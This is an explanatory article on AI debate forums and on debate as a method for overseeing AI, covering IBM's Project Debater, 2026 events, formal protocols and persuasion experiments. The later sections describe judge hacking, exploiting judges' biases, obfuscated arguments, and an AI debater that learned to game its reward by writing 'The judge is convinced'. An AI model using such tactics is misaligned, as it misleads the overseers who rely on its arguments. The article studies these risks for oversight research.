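# Public debate forums where AI systems and people defend claims

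## What a public debate forum is and which ones exist

A public debate forum is a venue with fixed rules where speakers defend opposing claims before an audience. People have run such forums for centuries in parliaments, universities and, later, broadcasting studios. Since 2018, some of the speakers have been AI systems. IBM put a computer on stage against champion debaters in 2018 and 2019, and a Chinese research institute fielded mixed teams of students and AI agents in 2026. On a few websites, visitors can watch two language models (AI systems trained on text) debate a question and then vote on it. AI safety researchers are interested in debate because they hope that a person who cannot check an expert AI system's answer directly could still judge it by watching two such systems argue.

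### The parts of a forum

A forum has seven parts: a claim, debaters, rules, evidence, a judge, a reward and a public record. In an invented example, a city has opened a bus lane on its main street, and a forum hosts a debate on the claim that the lane has shortened the average bus journey. A debater is any person or AI system that argues for one side. Here a language model defends the claim and a shopkeeper from the street attacks it. The rules set the speaking order, the time limits and whether the debaters may question each other. The model's evidence is a month of journey times from the bus company. The shopkeeper replies that the month was August, when the schools were on holiday and the roads were empty.

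The judge decides which side is right and can be one listener, a panel, the whole audience or another AI system. In the example, 200 residents vote before and after the debate. The reward is what a debater gains by winning, perhaps a cash prize for the shopkeeper and a higher ranking for the model. The public record contains the speeches, sources and votes, so a resident who doubts the August figures can look them up a month later. If the rules allowed no reply, the residents would not hear about August.

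### Three aims and how to measure them

An organiser may want to inform the audience, so that the residents learn more about the bus lane. Another may want to rank the debaters, as a chess tournament does. A third may want to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. For example, the council wants to rely on the model's traffic analysis, but no councillor can check it, so the debate is meant to expose its errors. Each aim needs its own measurement, though people often talk as if success at one were success at all of them.

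Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the debate. For the bus lane, it might come from the company's complete journey records, which an experimenter could hold back until after the vote. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge ends up answering correctly, so measuring it takes many debates with a ground truth for each. Persuasion is a change in what listeners believe, whether toward the truth or away from it. Suppose the share of residents who believe the lane sped up the buses rises from 40% to 60%. The debater has been equally persuasive whether the lane did speed them up, so that more residents are now right, or slowed them down, so that more are now wrong.

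*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, an experiment published in May 2025, tested whether people came to agree more with their opponent after debating either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Without that information, the estimated odds were 22% higher, but the margin of error was too wide to establish a difference. These figures measure persuasion, not whether people moved toward a correct answer.

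To test whether debate helps with supervision, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody opposes it. In the example, the residents would hear only the model, not the shopkeeper. If judges are no more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent has not helped them find the right answer.

### IBM's Project Debater

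The best-documented forum with an AI system on stage is the one IBM built around Project Debater. IBM began work on the system in 2012, after its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, aiming for it to debate a human champion live.

IBM first showed the system to outsiders in San Francisco on 18 June 2018. Reed, the only academic the company invited, counted about 50 journalists in the room (*IBM's debating computer*, 2018). The system debated Noa Ovadia, Israel's national champion in 2016, who opposed subsidies for space exploration, and Dan Zafrir, who opposed wider use of telemedicine. In each debate, both sides gave a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, the company took the topics from a curated list but had never trained the system on them, and a snap poll after the space debate found that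 most of the audience thought the machine had enriched their knowledge more than Ovadia had.

Reporters were impressed but had reservations. Kelleher (2018), in *IBM’s Jeopardy-Winning AI Is Now Ready to Debate You*, praised the amount of evidence the system could marshal but found that its answers sometimes rambled. The Associated Press story *Computer ‘wins’ debate against humans, despite flaws in form and reasoning* (2018), published in the South China Morning Post, noted irrelevant sources and gaps in the reasoning. Accounts differ on who won. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* credits the system with one win and one near tie, The Irish Times reported a draw, and a 2021 press summary from Nature Asia says the system had yet to win a debate. IBM's own account names no winner. The 2018 event is therefore poor evidence of how well the system debates.

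#### How the system built a speech

Project Debater predates the language models that now write whole arguments unaided. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes its four modules, most of which found, sorted and rephrased text that people had already written.

The first module mined arguments from newspapers. Before any debate, the software split some 400 million articles into sentences and indexed them. Once it had a motion, it searched the index using fixed patterns. *Advances in Debating Technologies* (Slonim, 2021) describes a pattern made up of a word for research, "that", the topic and an emotionally loaded word, in that order. For a debate on gambling, this pattern finds a sentence reporting research that gambling is a public health issue. Neural networks then ranked the results by how likely each was to be a real argument. The software also had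 to work out which side a sentence helped, which is difficult because a complaint can favour the topic, as in "The alternatives to fossil fuel are more expensive". The 2019 version used rules to find contrasting phrases such as "alternatives to", and two separate sentiment analysers had to agree before the system used a piece of evidence.

A second module held general arguments that people had written or edited by hand. If the motion was to ban something, for instance, the system could retrieve the argument that bans create black markets. The module also held quotations and analogies, so some of the lines that sounded eloquent to the audience came from IBM's staff.

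To prepare rebuttals, the third module listed claims that the opponent might make, drawing on the newspapers, the hand-edited store and a website of debate topics. Speech recognition turned the opponent's speech into text, and the software checked which of the listed claims appeared in it and retrieved a reply to each match. It also had stock responses to loaded words such as "harmful". The fourth module removed duplicate arguments, grouped the rest by similarity, found a theme for each group, such as poverty, and filled a template paragraph by paragraph. IBM told the audience that the greeting was scripted.

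#### The 2019 match

On 11 February 2019, Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world debating championships, before 700 to 800 people in San Francisco. Intelligence Squared US, a nonprofit that stages debates, hosted the match. The motion was that government should subsidise preschool. IBM picked it from its set of test motions because it had a good chance of producing a meaningful debate. That choice helped the system somewhat, but the motion had never been in the training data. Both sides learned the topic 15 minutes before going on stage, neither could use the internet, and the speeches followed the 2018 format.

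The system argued in favour, citing studies that found preschool helps break the cycle of poverty. Natarajan answered that the money would do more good elsewhere and that some children would still miss out. According to CNN (2019), the two differed most clearly in their rebuttals. Natarajan answered particular points, while the system's rebuttal seemed more like a continuation of its opening speech, and it made its best counterarguments only in the closing statement. The design probably explains part of this, since software that matches a speech against a list of expected claims can say little about a claim that isn't on the list.

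Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported the subsidy and 13% opposed it. Afterwards, 62% supported it and 30% opposed it. The rules gave the win to the side that gained more votes, so Natarajan won by 17 percentage points. Government Technology reports that 416 people voted both times, which makes the net movement about 70 people. VentureBeat (2019) called the result an apparent draw because 17% had moved on each side, but that counts the same movement twice.

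Slonim and his co-authors fairly object to this way of scoring. With 79% of the audience already on its side, the system had only 21% left to win, while Natarajan had 87%. The same totals could also have come from people switching sides for no good reason. If about a quarter of each camp had done so, the larger camp would have lost some 20 points and gained about 3. Most observers thought Natarajan was the better debater, and the vote is consistent with that, but it cannot establish it by itself.

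In another poll that evening, more than half of the audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and about 20% said the same of Natarajan, according to VentureBeat. Government Technology reports the opposite result, without figures. If VentureBeat is right, the audience found Project Debater more informative but moved toward Natarajan's position. The knowledge poll recorded only what people felt they had learned, since nobody tested them. The vote on the debate itself couldn't be checked against a correct answer either, because, as Aya Soffer of IBM said before the match, "In debate, there's no right or wrong answer."

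IBM also tested Project Debater on 78 motions. Slonim and colleagues had 15 crowd workers rate each opening speech without knowing who or what had produced it. Project Debater scored well above the other automatic systems, including a version of the early language model GPT-2, and somewhat below human experts. In a further test, 20 raters read an opening speech from the system, a human reply and the system's second speech. On 50 of the 78 motions, their average agreement that the system's performance was decent was at least 4 out of 5. These tests are better evidence than the match because they cover many topics, but the raters read transcripts, and the longer test did not compare the system with a human debater. Later in 2019, the system assisted two human teams at the Cambridge Union as they debated whether AI will do more harm than good (Fortune, 2019).

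### Forums in 2026

On 18 October 2026, two teams of four debated whether people still need to learn programming in the age of AI. The debate was a side event at a conference on AI and protein science in Beijing's Huairou Science City. On each team, two doctoral students from the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke first and third, and two AI agents spoke second and fourth. A team under Wang Yuanzhuo at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology built the agents and the platform, called Jixia, according to *博士生和智能体组队辩论，“硅基队友”的嘴皮子有多厉害？* (2026) on 京报网, the Beijing Daily group's website.

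The fullest account is 千龙网's *北京怀柔科学城上演特殊辩论赛 4名博士生带“AI队友”打辩论* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's story. Sun Yunhai, a physics student arguing for programming, asked whether calculators had made arithmetic lessons pointless. The team also asked how someone who cannot program would spot an error in an AI system's output. An AI agent on the other side replied that a driver who cannot code can still catch a wrong route by checking another map. One of its human team-mates drew applause by pointing out that AI had helped write the debating platform. Bu Dongbo, a co-chair of the conference, said the agents composed their speeches on the spot in response to earlier speakers.

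The judges favoured the side against programming, the audience favoured the side for it, and the organisers called it a draw. 千龙网 gives no vote counts and mentions no vote before the debate, so we can't tell whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. An expert at the event said the teams were really disputing whether everybody should learn to program or only those who need it. That is a fault in the claim, which the debaters could not have fixed by arguing better. Sun, who was named best debater, said that human partners can agree on tactics beforehand, but it is hard to predict what an AI partner will say next.

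In a simpler contest in Jiaxing on 25 November, a young debater, Meng Na, faced an AI robot in an exhibition match on how to train young officials. 中华网's news report *人机交锋激荡青年思想火花 嘉兴市青年理论辩论赛决赛举行* (2026) describes the human's appeals to experience and emotion but gives no result. The match was part of a competition whose stated purpose was to spread the message of a Communist Party plenum, which is different from finding out which side is right.

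The live panel of 14 September 2026 had famous participants and much looser rules. Zev Shalev, a journalist, questioned Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini together for about an hour. All three models received the same transcript and responded to one another by name. Shalev (2026), in *THREE AIs ADMIT ON AIR THEY PROTECT THEIR MAKERS*, reports that about a thousand people watched. When asked whether it protects its own interests, Claude answered "Yes, sometimes" and pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. ChatGPT conceded that an earlier answer had been "a dodge in effect". Gemini attributed a tendency toward caution to guardrails shaped by Google.

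The answers presented as confessions in Shalev's headline are weak evidence of favouritism, because a model pressed for an admission can produce a plausible one whatever its actual habits. Claude's own output included a warning that it sounds about the same whether it is certain or guessing. A proper test would ask each model matched questions about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and compare how harsh its answers are about its maker and about the rivals. The models on the panel also could not hear the clips that Shalev played and had no live search, so they relied on what he read to them. Claude twice responded to questions meant for Gemini.

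Small web services offer debates on demand. BotBicker, an early-stage project by a single developer, randomly assigns two language models to opposite sides of a controversial proposition. The user votes, reads both arguments and votes again, and only then learns which model argued which side. Random sides and hidden names are sensible because they keep brand loyalty out of the vote. The developer also hopes to rank models by how often they change minds, assuming that a biased model will do worse when arguing against its bias. That may be true, but a model that is good at defending falsehoods would also rise in the ranking. The service's description doesn't show how many people use it or whether they learn anything.

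### Which parts each forum has

| Part | Project Debater, 2019 | Beijing, October 2026 | Live panel, September 2026 | BotBicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | One motion | One question, loosely worded | No single claim | A proposition |
| Debaters | AI system against a champion | Two mixed teams | Three models, no assigned sides | Two models, random sides |
| Rules | Timed speeches | Set speaking order, then free debate | Host's questions | Two written arguments |
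| Evidence | Stored news articles; no checking step | Mostly examples and analogies; no checking reported | What the host read out | No checking described |
| Judge | Audience, before and after | Judges and audience | None | The user, before and after |
| Reward | The win | The win and a best-debater title | None | None yet; a ranking planned |
| Public record | Video, transcript and vote totals | News coverage | Recording | None described |

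None of the four could measure how accurate its judges were, because none gave its debaters a question with a known answer. Some features the four lack exist elsewhere: Community Notes on the social network X has a system for rating corrections, Arena turns public votes into rankings of language models, and the debaters in the Rootclaim debate on the origin of Covid-19 bet money on the verdict.

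## Why a contest might favour the true claim

A skilled speaker can make a false claim sound plausible, so debate can lead a judge to the right answer only if defending the truth gives a debater some advantage that doesn't depend on eloquence. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that honest debaters have such an advantage because a liar has to keep a whole account consistent, while the opponent has to show only one inconsistency. The paper describes a game built on this idea as a way of training AI systems.

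### The debate game

Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge who has followed the exchange picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so Bob benefits from exposing Alice's errors and gains nothing by helping to hide them.

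In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They have followed a single line of dispute instead of listing every argument about beaches, prices and weather. If both always chose their best reply, the end of that line shows the judge which answer would win if every argument were considered. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

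The argument that a contest favours the true claim depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Debaters who practise against each other should learn that honesty wins where the assumption holds, but would become better liars where it fails. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical framework for studying when debate favours the truth, and they propose rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

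"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reports one small experiment. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a simple image classifier, did not. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images when the other program had to name its false digit at the start, and on 74.4% when it could leave its answer open. The 88.9% is not strictly comparable with the 59.4%, because a judge who knows both claims chooses between two digits instead of ten. The programs also could not misreport a pixel, whereas a debater using words can misreport almost anything.

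### Adding up 1,024 journey times

Calculations provide the clearest support for the assumption. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, but adding up bus journey times works the same way. Suppose the bus company from the earlier example has records of 1,024 journeys since the new lane opened. Alice claims that the total is 18,432 minutes, an average of 18 minutes per journey. The true total is 20,480 minutes, an average of 20. Bob has added up all the records, but the judge has time to look up only one.

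Alice must first state a total for each half of the list, which contains 512 journeys. The judge checks that her two figures add up to 18,432, and she loses at once if they don't. Bob then picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits that half in two. The lists shrink to 256 journeys, then 128, and after ten rounds a single journey remains. The judge looks it up, and Alice wins if the record matches her figure. Otherwise Bob wins.

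Alice can't give true figures for both halves, because they would add up to the true total of 20,480 minutes and not to her claim. If the halves really took 10,000 and 10,480 minutes, she can state 10,000 and 8,432, which puts the whole error in the second half, or she can spread the error over both. She can even overstate one half if she understates the other by more. At least one figure is always false, and Bob picks that half. Alice's new claim is a false total for a shorter list, so the same reasoning applies again. After ten rounds she is left with a false figure for one journey, perhaps 21 minutes for a bus that took 23.

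If Alice's original total is true, she can win by giving true figures throughout, whichever halves Bob picks. Whether the total is true or false, the judge reaches the right decision with ten additions and one look at the records.

Alice has to state the totals for both halves before Bob chooses one. If she could wait, she would put the error in the half he didn't choose. Bob also has to know which half is false. If he knew only that the overall total was wrong, and Alice had hidden the whole error in one journey, he would have to guess at each split and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row.

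### The complexity result

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, which a computer can answer quickly. "Quickly" here means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, the judge can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku.

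Irving and colleagues prove that a debate can take the judge as far as PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it had to run. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Written as a formula, Alice wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in order, and H is the judge's quick check, which gives 1 for yes. In words, Alice has an opening statement that lets her answer any reply Bob makes, and so on until the judge says yes. Each extra turn lets the debate settle a harder kind of question.

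The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always find their best statement, no matter how much computing that takes. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. The judge in the proof is a program designed to fit the problem, so the proof doesn't show that any particular person could do the job. The authors call these results analogies.

Under the same assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly. Cross-examination keeps this number low. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and its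 two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, this takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. No method can do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all n bits of its input requires reading at least log₂ n bits.

Those numbers don't convert directly into human time. Each check in the proof covers a single logical operation and takes a moment, while checking whether a source supports a sentence might take an hour. The proof also requires Alice to write out the entire calculation and both debaters to have unlimited computing power.

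### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a debater may well have to guess. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find in reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in debate experiments.

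One example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of those claims is false. Bob has to pick a range at random, and Alice splits it into ten smaller ones. She almost always wins, although both debaters know she is lying.

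#### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, close this loophole by making Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. She now has to show her work when she claims that a range has no factors, and for a very large number she can't. The honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument grows. To check a long contract drafted by an AI system, for example, a person would read a small, fixed number of its sentences. The researchers also used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check their main theorem for judges who answer with some randomness.

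The disadvantage is that a debater must spell out everything in advance. Halving the list of bus journeys, by contrast, worked well because Alice had to supply only the few details Bob disputed. Many expert judgements have also never been spelled out at all.

#### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the splitting but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. In the prime-number example, it runs as follows:

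1. Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob has run the quick test and puts the probability at 0%. Alice would earn a small reward if his estimate favoured her claim, so here she earns nothing.
2. Alice states whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits her claim into ten subclaims, one for each range.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of answers is. He knows that exactly one range contains a factor but not which, so each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true.
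4. The rules compare Bob's new estimates with his old one. If they imply a higher or lower figure than before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction correctly and loses if she predicted the opposite. In this case they still imply that the number isn't prime, so she gains nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's 90% as the estimate in dispute.
6. When a subclaim is small enough, the judge answers it directly. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between that answer and Bob's last estimate.

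Alice's trick now fails. Suppose the judge could check a whole range at once, and Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the range has no factor and she gains 0.1 points, but one time in ten it has one and she loses 0.9 points. On average she gains nothing, but under the older rules she would have won nine such debates out of ten. She can gain on average only by finding a range where Bob's estimate is clearly wrong, which is as hard as finding the factor.

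Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice, on average, can't tell from the truth. He needs more computing than she does, and the extra amount rises steeply with q, the number of subclaims in each split. One factor in their bound is 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when arguments split into a few parts at a time. The rewards also grow from round to round, which lets an honest Alice win back what she lost to false estimates earlier.

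The protocol also sometimes rejects true claims. If the number really is prime and Alice defends it range by range, Bob can express a slight doubt about every range and give the whole claim a low probability. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one that small doubts can't overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For a claim that needs all ten ranges to be free of factors, ρ is 10. A majority vote among studies is more stable, with a ρ of about 4 if two thirds of them support a drug.

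An honest Alice needs to find only one stable argument. If the number is prime, she could point to the quick test itself. A prime passes it with every trial number, while any other large odd number fails with at least three quarters of them. If no stable argument exists, she loses even though she is right. The protocol allows this because it can't distinguish an honest fragile argument from an obfuscated one.

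A July 2026 revision of the proof corrected an error in the main theorem. The error came from defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's own probability. One way to make an argument stable is to back each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. In *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a blogger objects that a debater could supply evidence that only looks independent, such as ten studies that all reuse one faulty dataset. The blogger adds that no debate specialist has checked the argument. The corrected definition of stability allows for errors that occur together, but the judge still cannot verify that the evidence is independent.

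#### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if its measured sensitivity exceeds a set limit. If he doesn't object, he picks a part at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on it, and the debate moves to that part.

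Suppose Alice says that a method is sound because most of 99 published papers support it. If she claims 66 supporters but most of the 99 papers don't support the method, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly counted. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she claims only 50 supporters, one wrongly counted paper would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. So he objects that the claim is too sensitive to a single error.

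The chance of catching a false claim shrinks as arguments get deeper. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions would be enough to be 99% sure of catching it. That is a lot, but a complete check with 99 parts at each level would cover more than nine billion items.

In this protocol, each debater's best strategy is to play honestly whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. The 2025 guarantee held only on average, and Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that, in this framework, no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A substantially better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their answers.

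### When the judge is predictably wrong

All these protocols end with a judge answering a small question. Random mistakes do little harm, because several judges can look at the same question or one judge can look again, but a debater can exploit a systematic mistake. Suppose the judge always misreads one handwritten record of 21 minutes as 27. Alice can claim a total that is six minutes too high, report every other journey truthfully and put the whole error in that record. Bob traces the lie to the right place, the judge reads 27, and Alice wins. This judge reads 1,023 of the 1,024 records correctly and still gives the wrong verdict every time Alice does this.

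An error of six minutes hardly matters in a total of 20,480, but in an argument where every step must hold, one such error can reverse the conclusion. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that judge hacking could let dishonest debaters win debates that split claims into smaller ones. On their view, we should ask how badly the judge does on the worst questions a debater can steer toward, because the judge's average performance is a poor guide to that.

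Experiments have shown the danger. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), when one debater exploited a cognitive bias, human judges sided with that debater about 60% of the time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI debater trained without an opponent learned to write lines such as "The judge is convinced".

Voudouris and co-authors suggest that varied juries may help. A jury's variety matters more than its size, as a simple calculation shows. If eleven judges each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 92% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 25% of the time. So a bigger jury makes the result worse when a debater finds a question that misleads most people. A jury helps if its members have different blind spots, so that no single question misleads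 most of them. In early tests by Carro and colleagues, larger panels of AI judges that shared a model and a false belief did no better than smaller ones.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes rules meant to protect against the judge's errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument survives. With the bus records, letting Bob overrule one record in 1,024 would defeat any claim about the exact total, even a true one. Alice would have to defend a looser claim that one misread journey couldn't overturn, such as an average below 21 minutes.

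It is unclear which set of questions should define the fraction. A judge might be wrong on one in a thousand everyday questions and on most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer toward. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai objected that ε is hard to measure where nobody knows the correct answers. Dai also said that the questions relevant to one debate may be such a tiny fraction of all questions that Bob could overrule the answers to every one of them. Irving replied that expert teams with more time could sometimes produce better answers to compare against. Otherwise, researchers could raise ε until debates stop being useful and then lower it a little, though Irving said this option "isn't amazing". I find Dai's second point harder to answer, because if it is right, Bob could defeat true claims as easily as false ones.

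### What a public forum changes

The judge in the theory checks one small point and lets it decide the debate, which an untrained audience is unlikely to do. If Alice makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and Bob exposes the misleading one, listeners may still side with her because of the moving one. Irving and colleagues anticipated this and also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. When Alice opens with a falsehood that listeners already accept, Bob's refutation may depend on facts they reject. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges or giving more weight to those who judge well, but the audience at IBM's 2019 match just voted on the motion after hearing all the speeches.

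Public debaters are also far from optimal play. In the theory, the judge can take a statement as true when Bob leaves it unchallenged. In a public debate, Bob may have run out of time or never heard of the study Alice cited. When Project Debater left a claim unanswered, the claim might have been missing from its prepared list. "AI safety via debate" (2018) notes that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Researchers can avoid this in training by using the same model on both sides, but a forum that matches a language model against a shopkeeper can't. The shopkeeper may suspect that a company's total is wrong but, without its records, not know which half of the sum to dispute.

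Training doesn't guarantee good play either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists among its key assumptions some guarantee that debaters don't leave certain strategies untried during training. A forum that invites ready-made chatbots has no such guarantee.

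The hardest difference to remove is that some claims can't be settled by records alone. Whether the bus lane shortened the average journey can be split into smaller questions that records can answer. Whether the lane was good for the city depends on how much a few minutes saved by passengers count against a shop's lost customers, and no single record settles that. Irving and colleagues concede that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. Their method works when combining the evidence is as simple as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in other cases. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute points out in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the debate experiments reported by 2024 used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, which many real questions lack.

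Exposing a lie also proves less in ordinary argument. A false sum for half the journeys refutes Alice's total, because the total depends on it. But the lane may have sped up the buses even if the shopkeeper shows that the August figures are misleading. The model has lost one piece of evidence, and the audience needs figures from another month.

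## Rules for debates between people and AI systems

A language model can produce several hundred words in under a second, while a person debating it needs time to read, think and type. A forum's rules determine how much that difference matters. Trials that pitted models against human persuaders suggest the difference can matter a great deal, although most of them measured whether listeners were persuaded, not whether they reached the right answer.

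### How persuasive AI systems are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with one persuader and then rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. Listeners did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The researchers instructed the persuading models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, to argue with facts and evidence.

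Compared with the neutral chat, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Every group of people moved it less:

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | Online workers, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected people | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
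| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists at a major international competition; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, and the three skilled groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, and 43 came. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how much each earlier chat had changed the listener's mind, and read what the AI system would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per chat. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

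When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI systems' replies, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. Without limits, the systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the systems were held to about 55 words and 92 seconds, their lead fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

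Speed and length probably matter because they let a persuader make more claims. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per chat, and the restricted ones about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

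In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per listener and Claude by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the policy experiments, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

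All four experiments measured persuasion in text between strangers, with no opponent present. A listener who read 37 claims had nobody to point out which were wrong, so the set-up was closer to consultancy than to debate.

AI systems and people have looked more evenly matched in formal debates. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, staged 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side proposes a motion and the other opposes it. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, faced 20 experienced debaters over six turns, and five raters scored each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the people on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on evidence and originality. The AI advantage may have been smaller because opponents could reply, but the study also used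 an older model than the 2026 persuasion experiments did, and its raters were picking a winner. Repeating the debates in the same format with a current model would be a better test.

Personal information about opponents might widen the gap in persuasiveness between AI systems and people, but the evidence for this has weakened. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error and withdrew this result, because the corrected difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). GPT-4 with this information did beat ordinary people, but the experiment can't establish that the information was the reason.

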